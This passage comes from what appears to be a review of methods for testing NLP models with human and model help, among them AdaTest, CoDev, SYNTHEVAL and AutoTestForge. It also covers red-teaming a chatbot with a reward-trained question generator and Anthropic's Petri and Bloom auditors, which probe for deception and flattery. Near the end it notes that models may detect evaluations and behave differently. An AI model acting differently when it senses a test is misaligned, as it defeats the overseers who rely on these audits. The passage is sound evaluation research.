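|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, harder set (PAWS) | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, harder set (DynaSent) | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

AdaTest's cases improved the results on both harder sets, and in the great majority of runs they repaired topics in CheckList's suite without breaking others. CheckList's cases often broke other topics, and AdaTest's did too when the researchers stopped after one round. This suggests that the repeated testing mattered more than the source of the sentences. The repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary duplicate questions by 0.8 points, a statistically significant drop.

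Once a model has been trained on a test suite, that suite can no longer reliably test it. AdaTest makes new tests easy to produce. But a user who stops after the last repair has no new test results to show that it worked.

### AdaTest++ and the habits of testers

AdaTest suggests tests that resemble those already in a topic, so users have limited control over the direction of the search. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaTest++, which lets users describe in their own words the tests they want, such as sentences about friendship. It also keeps the topic tree visible, with counts of passes and failures for each branch, and adds a "Not sure" label alongside "Pass" and "Fail".

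The researchers also watched six specialists in algorithmic harm use an early version and turned their strategies into five reusable prompts. One is for generating tests of a given style about a given subject, such as stereotypes about religion. Another is for generating sentences that fit a pattern, such as praise for an employee's effort followed by a mild criticism. A specialist devised this pattern after the target model misread "They give their best effort, but they are always late".

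Six industry practitioners then used the finished tool for half an hour each. Three looked for bias in Microsoft's sentiment service, and three for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found about 0.8 failures per minute, within the 0.6 to 2 that Rastogi and colleagues give for the original AdaTest. The comparison is rough, because the earlier users had a fixed topic and starting tests, and nobody in the new study used the old version.

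The tool's language model wrote 80% of the failing tests for the sentiment service and 64% of those for the bot. People still chose what to test. Of the 27 topics they created, only two overlapped, so one tester's half-hour session is a poor guide to what another would find.

Some failures are obvious. The sentiment service labelled "She was born with a mental illness" negative. It also rated being born into a wealthy family as positive and being born into a poor family as negative. The bot claimed there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round. Whether other outputs count as failures depends on what the product is for. When asked for the best band, the bot named Radiohead, which Rastogi and colleagues count as a harm because such answers may favour Western culture.

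People used the "Not sure" label for questions that had no agreed answer. One person told the bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot replied 32, which is correct but ignores the false pattern in the question. A tool that offered only "Pass" and "Fail" would not have recorded this doubt.

Some participants in the study also showed confirmation bias. Two who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the sums it got right, so their saved tests could not show how often it failed. Another wanted to know whether the sentiment service was biased against Mormons and asked for sentences that show bias against them. "Negative" may be the right label for such sentences, so the user needed neutral sentences about Mormons and matching ones about other groups to test the suspicion.

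### CoDev: looking where two models disagree

A tester who stops finding failures may have repaired the model or may have stopped searching in the right places. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, address this with CoDev, which trains a small local model on one concept, such as "religion does not connote sentiment". The global model is the one under repair, which has to handle everything. GPT-3 writes new examples of the concept, and the program picks an example x for the user to label with a probability proportional to

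|f(x) − fᵢ(x)|

where f is the global model and fᵢ the local model. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so the user's label improves one of them. The program retrains both and repeats the process until they agree.

Khani and Ribeiro illustrate this with linear models that predict a number from three features. In the concept, the first two features are always equal. The user supplies one example, (1, 1, 0), with the right answer 2. The original data also has one example, (0, 1, 1), with the right answer 2. Each model takes the smallest weights that fit its data, as measured by the sum of their squares:

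local weights: (1, 1, 0)

global weights: (2/3, 4/3, 2/3)

The local model predicts 0 on the input (0, 0, 1), and the global model predicts 2/3. If the user confirms that 0 is right, the global weights become (0, 2, 0). After this one question, the two models agree on every input in the concept, although their weights differ. Asking about (2, 2, 0) would not have helped, because both models already predicted 4.

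To test CoDev on real text, Khani and Ribeiro used the duplicate-question model that Ribeiro and Lundberg had debugged with AdaTest, along with its test data for six concepts. Ribeiro and Lundberg had stopped when further failures became hard to find. CoDev soon found about five more kinds of bug in each concept, with many failures of each kind. This is good evidence that Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped too early. But Khani and Ribeiro don't report comparing CoDev with another session of AdaTest, so some of the bugs may have been found simply because of the extra searching.

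They also checked whether teaching a model a second concept made it worse at the first. For one pair of concepts, they labelled 50 sentences on which the model's answer changed after the second concept was added. With AdaTest's data, the addition broke 24 correct answers and fixed 2 wrong ones, compared with 7 broken and 5 fixed with CoDev's data. These counts don't measure how often answers changed.

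CoDev can also correct for biased seed data. In one experiment, the seed data was ten product reviews in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. The base model got 82.6% of a balanced set of such reviews right. Training on more reviews with the same bias lowered this to 80.7%, while five rounds of CoDev raised it to 94.5%. Another model supplied the labels, which made the experiment cheap to run but left out the mistakes human labellers would make.

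CoDev has no special advantage when people only choose from existing text. It scored 91.9% on two inference concepts, compared with 91.6% for the standard method of choosing the examples the model was least sure about.

CoDev sometimes asks users about examples on which the two models agree, since both may have learned the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. In a pilot study, four users worked with CoDev for five to seven rounds, and the models' disagreements gradually moved to sentences whose right answer the users could not decide themselves.

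### Polyjuice: a program edits and people label

In *Polyjuice* (2021), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences so that it could write counterfactual examples. The user supplies a sentence and a code for the kind of change, such as negation, insertion or a change of quantity, and can mark where the change should go. If the user asks for a negation of "The hotel is good for families", the model might produce "The hotel is not good for families".

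The program cannot determine whether an edit has changed the right answer. An insertion may reverse a review's sentiment without changing its topic. People therefore label the results, which takes less effort than writing them (around 70% less, according to Wu and colleagues).

Ribeiro and Lundberg later used Polyjuice's labelled edits to repair their duplicate-question model. After training on thousands of these edits, the model's accuracy on PAWS was 37.8%, down from 44.4% before any repair. The edits fixed two topics in CheckList's suite and broke one, while AdaTest's 250 or so tests fixed 11 and broke none. Polyjuice's edits were not aimed at this model's faults, so the result mainly shows that a few targeted examples can help more than many general ones.

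### SYNTHEVAL: a second model finds the hard cases

In *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), people never see most of the generated text. The researchers had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write 100,000 sentences for each of two tasks, sentiment and toxicity. They began each prompt with five words from an existing dataset to keep the sentences varied. The sentences had no gold labels, so the researchers had both Llama 2 and the model being tested classify them, then kept the 10,000 on which the two models' probabilities differed most.

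People then looked for common phrases among these sentences, read examples and guessed what had caused the errors. They turned each guess into a template with a known answer. The language model's opinion therefore decides which sentences people look at, and a person decides the expected answer. These are some of the resulting failure rates for two sentiment classifiers, in percent:

| Template, with one filling | Right answer | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
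|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." | Positive | 97.2 | 89.8 |
| "It isn't true that this book isn't nice." | Positive | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| "There can't be any better book than this one." | Positive | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| "I was blown away by this book." | Positive | 100.0 | 1.2 |
| "This book is a perfect little atrocity." | Negative | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first template resembles CheckList's late negation, which testers had thought of without any generated text. The last two are more surprising. Few people would list "blown away" as a capability to test, and the phrase was found because it kept recurring in sentences where the models disagreed.

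Other patterns were harder to use. DistilBERT mistook a sarcastic remark about the casting of Nicolas Cage for praise, but Zhao and colleagues could not write a template that would stay ironic however it was filled in. They had the same trouble with similes. Like HateCheck, their suite leaves out some of the hardest language because its test cases need clear labels.

Quirks in the generating model's output can also shape the tests. Llama sometimes ended a sentence with random characters, so the researchers tested toxic sentences with 60 to 70 meaningless characters attached. Both toxicity classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, failed at least 94% of the time. With only ten characters attached, DistilBERT failed 16.3% of the time and RoBERTa never failed. The results for the long strings are weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle ordinary posts.

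### Tests without a human author

Test sets are easy to enlarge when people don't read each case. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) generated 500,000 different questions by having the language model Gopher continue the words "List of questions to ask someone". They put these questions to a chatbot based on the same model, and a classifier judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive.

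They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most effective version, more than 40% of the questions drew such replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Most of the questions therefore tested the same weakness, and thousands of them give little more information than a few, as with cases from a single template. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model kept the questions more varied but made them less effective.

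*Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) avoids machine-written labels by having the language model write hypotheses instead of test cases. The language model receives a description of the data and the task, such as predicting illness from patients' records, and suggests groups on which the model being tested may do badly. A program then checks each suggestion against existing labelled data, using the dataset's labels as the expected answers, and discards any that the data does not support. The method can only test groups that the dataset contains, so it cannot invent a sentence with an unusual negation.

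#### AutoTestForge's vote

*AutoTestForge* (2025) automates the whole of CheckList's procedure. A language model describes a sentence structure, writes templates and lexicons for it, and assigns the label. The prompt also tells it to score each template for fluency and return only those with at least 9.5 out of 10. A program fills the slots, and five classifiers vote on the label of each case:

| Voters that agree with the intended label | What happens to the case |
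|---|---|
| 5 | The program drops it as too easy |
| 3 or 4 | The program keeps it |
| 0 to 2 | GPT-3.5 rewrites it |

A vote can catch a bad label, but it also penalises a good test of a weakness that most of the classifiers share. For example, "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is correctly labelled "positive". If three of the five classifiers label it "negative" because of the word "awful", the program treats the case as faulty and has it rewritten.

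The program then adds variations by swapping words for related ones, inserting details such as nationality or religion, adding typos and running adversarial searches. A final vote removes every case that all five voters get right. At least one voter got each remaining case wrong, so the voters' average failure rate on the finished suite must be at least 20%, however good they are. Two of the four classifiers tested on each task were also voters.

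*AutoTestForge* reports average failure rates of 30.9% for sentiment and 34.6% for similarity of meaning, compared with 16.0% and 17.8% for CheckList. The voting and the adversarial searches both favour cases that models fail, so the higher rates do not show that the machine-written templates are better.

The added variations can also make labels wrong. One swap turns "delicious food" into "acceptable food", which is barely positive, but the case keeps its positive label. A score for word likelihood reduces such swaps but doesn't eliminate them. A program that grades text quality rated 0.7% of cases as low quality before the variations and 31.9% after. That program does not check labels, and the paper reports no human check of them either.

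This evidence doesn't show whether people or models write better templates. After the variations, GPT-4o failed 37.4% of the sentiment cases based on human templates and 24.6% of those based on fully machine-written ones. But for similarity of meaning, it failed 19.1% of the cases based on human templates and 34.1% of those based on fully machine-written ones.

### Automated auditors: Petri and Bloom

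Unlike a classifier, which returns a label, a chatbot or an agent may take many steps before it does anything wrong. Anthropic released two tools for such cases in 2025. One of them, Petri, starts from short instructions in plain language, such as a request to find out whether a model will deceive its user to reach a goal. A language model called the auditor plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the model being tested calls, and can go back and try another approach. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on a few dozen qualities, including deception and flattery. In its first trial, Anthropic used 111 instructions to test 14 models.

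Bloom measures one behaviour at a time. The tester describes the behaviour and can add sample conversations. Language models then analyse the description, invent scenarios, play them out with the model being tested, and score the results. The main figure is the share of conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. A new run can use new scenarios, so a model is less likely to do well just because the test was in its training data.

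To check the scoring, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with the scores of several judges. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the transcripts, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high could still have a perfect correlation of 1, but it would count too many conversations as reaching 7. The choice of judge therefore affects the published rate, just as the choice of similarity threshold affects results when testers compare free-form answers.

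The invented settings are another source of error, because a target may detect that a company or a tool's output is fictional and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, models could often distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. A low score from an automated auditor may therefore reflect how the target behaves when it detects a test.

### Decisions that remain with people

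Generating tests requires choosing what to test. The practitioners who used AdaTest++ drew on their own experience at first, and one wrote sums because a child's mathematics book was nearby. A language model can also propose topics, but it lacks information about which mistakes would hurt a particular company's customers. Perez and colleagues also warn that a biased generator will write fewer questions about some groups and subjects, and generating more questions only partly makes up for this.

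People also have to confirm that the expected answers are right, at least for a sample. A template reduces this work because one decision covers every case made from it, which is an advantage of SYNTHEVAL over tools that generate each case separately. On topics such as religion or politics, the person who confirms the answer should belong to the group concerned, because outsiders often misjudged what members would post.

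Severity has to be judged separately from the number of failures. The question-answering bot's opinion about Radiohead and its claim about the shape of the Earth each count as one failure, as would a wrong dose in a medical answer. A language model can rate severity, but someone who knows how people will use the product first has to define what counts as severe.

#### Shared blind spots

A tool that relies on a second model can miss the mistakes that both models make. SYNTHEVAL's reference model, Llama 2, got 93.0% of a standard sentiment dataset right, and the RoBERTa classifier it helped to test got 92.4%. On 1,000 such sentences, RoBERTa would make 76 errors and Llama 70. What their disagreements reveal depends on how many errors they share:

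| | Errors unrelated | 50 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's errors that cause a disagreement | 71 | 26 |
| RoBERTa's errors that both models make | 5 | 50 |
| Disagreements caused by Llama's errors | 65 | 20 |

If the two models' errors are unrelated, nearly all of RoBERTa's mistakes show up as disagreements, though Llama is wrong in almost half of the disagreements. If the models share 50 errors, a person never sees two thirds of RoBERTa's mistakes. The calculation assumes only two possible labels, so two wrong answers always match.

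The overlap is likely to be larger when the models are related. In Perez and colleagues' study, the generator and the chatbot were the same model, and the classifier was a smaller version of it. In the AdaTest++ study, GPT-3 both suggested tests for the question-answering bot and answered the questions. Users marked the answers themselves, so they could catch false claims that GPT-3 would have marked as correct, but they could not easily notice questions that GPT-3 did not suggest.

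A judge from a different developer may share fewer errors, but models trained on similar text can still go wrong in the same way. The only direct check is for people to read some of the replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose it flags 40 of 1,000 replies. Reading those 40 shows how many are false alarms, but not how many failures the judge missed. If a person also reads 100 of the other 960 at random and finds no failures, then by the rule of three, the failure rate among the 960 could still be as high as about 3%, or about 29 missed failures.
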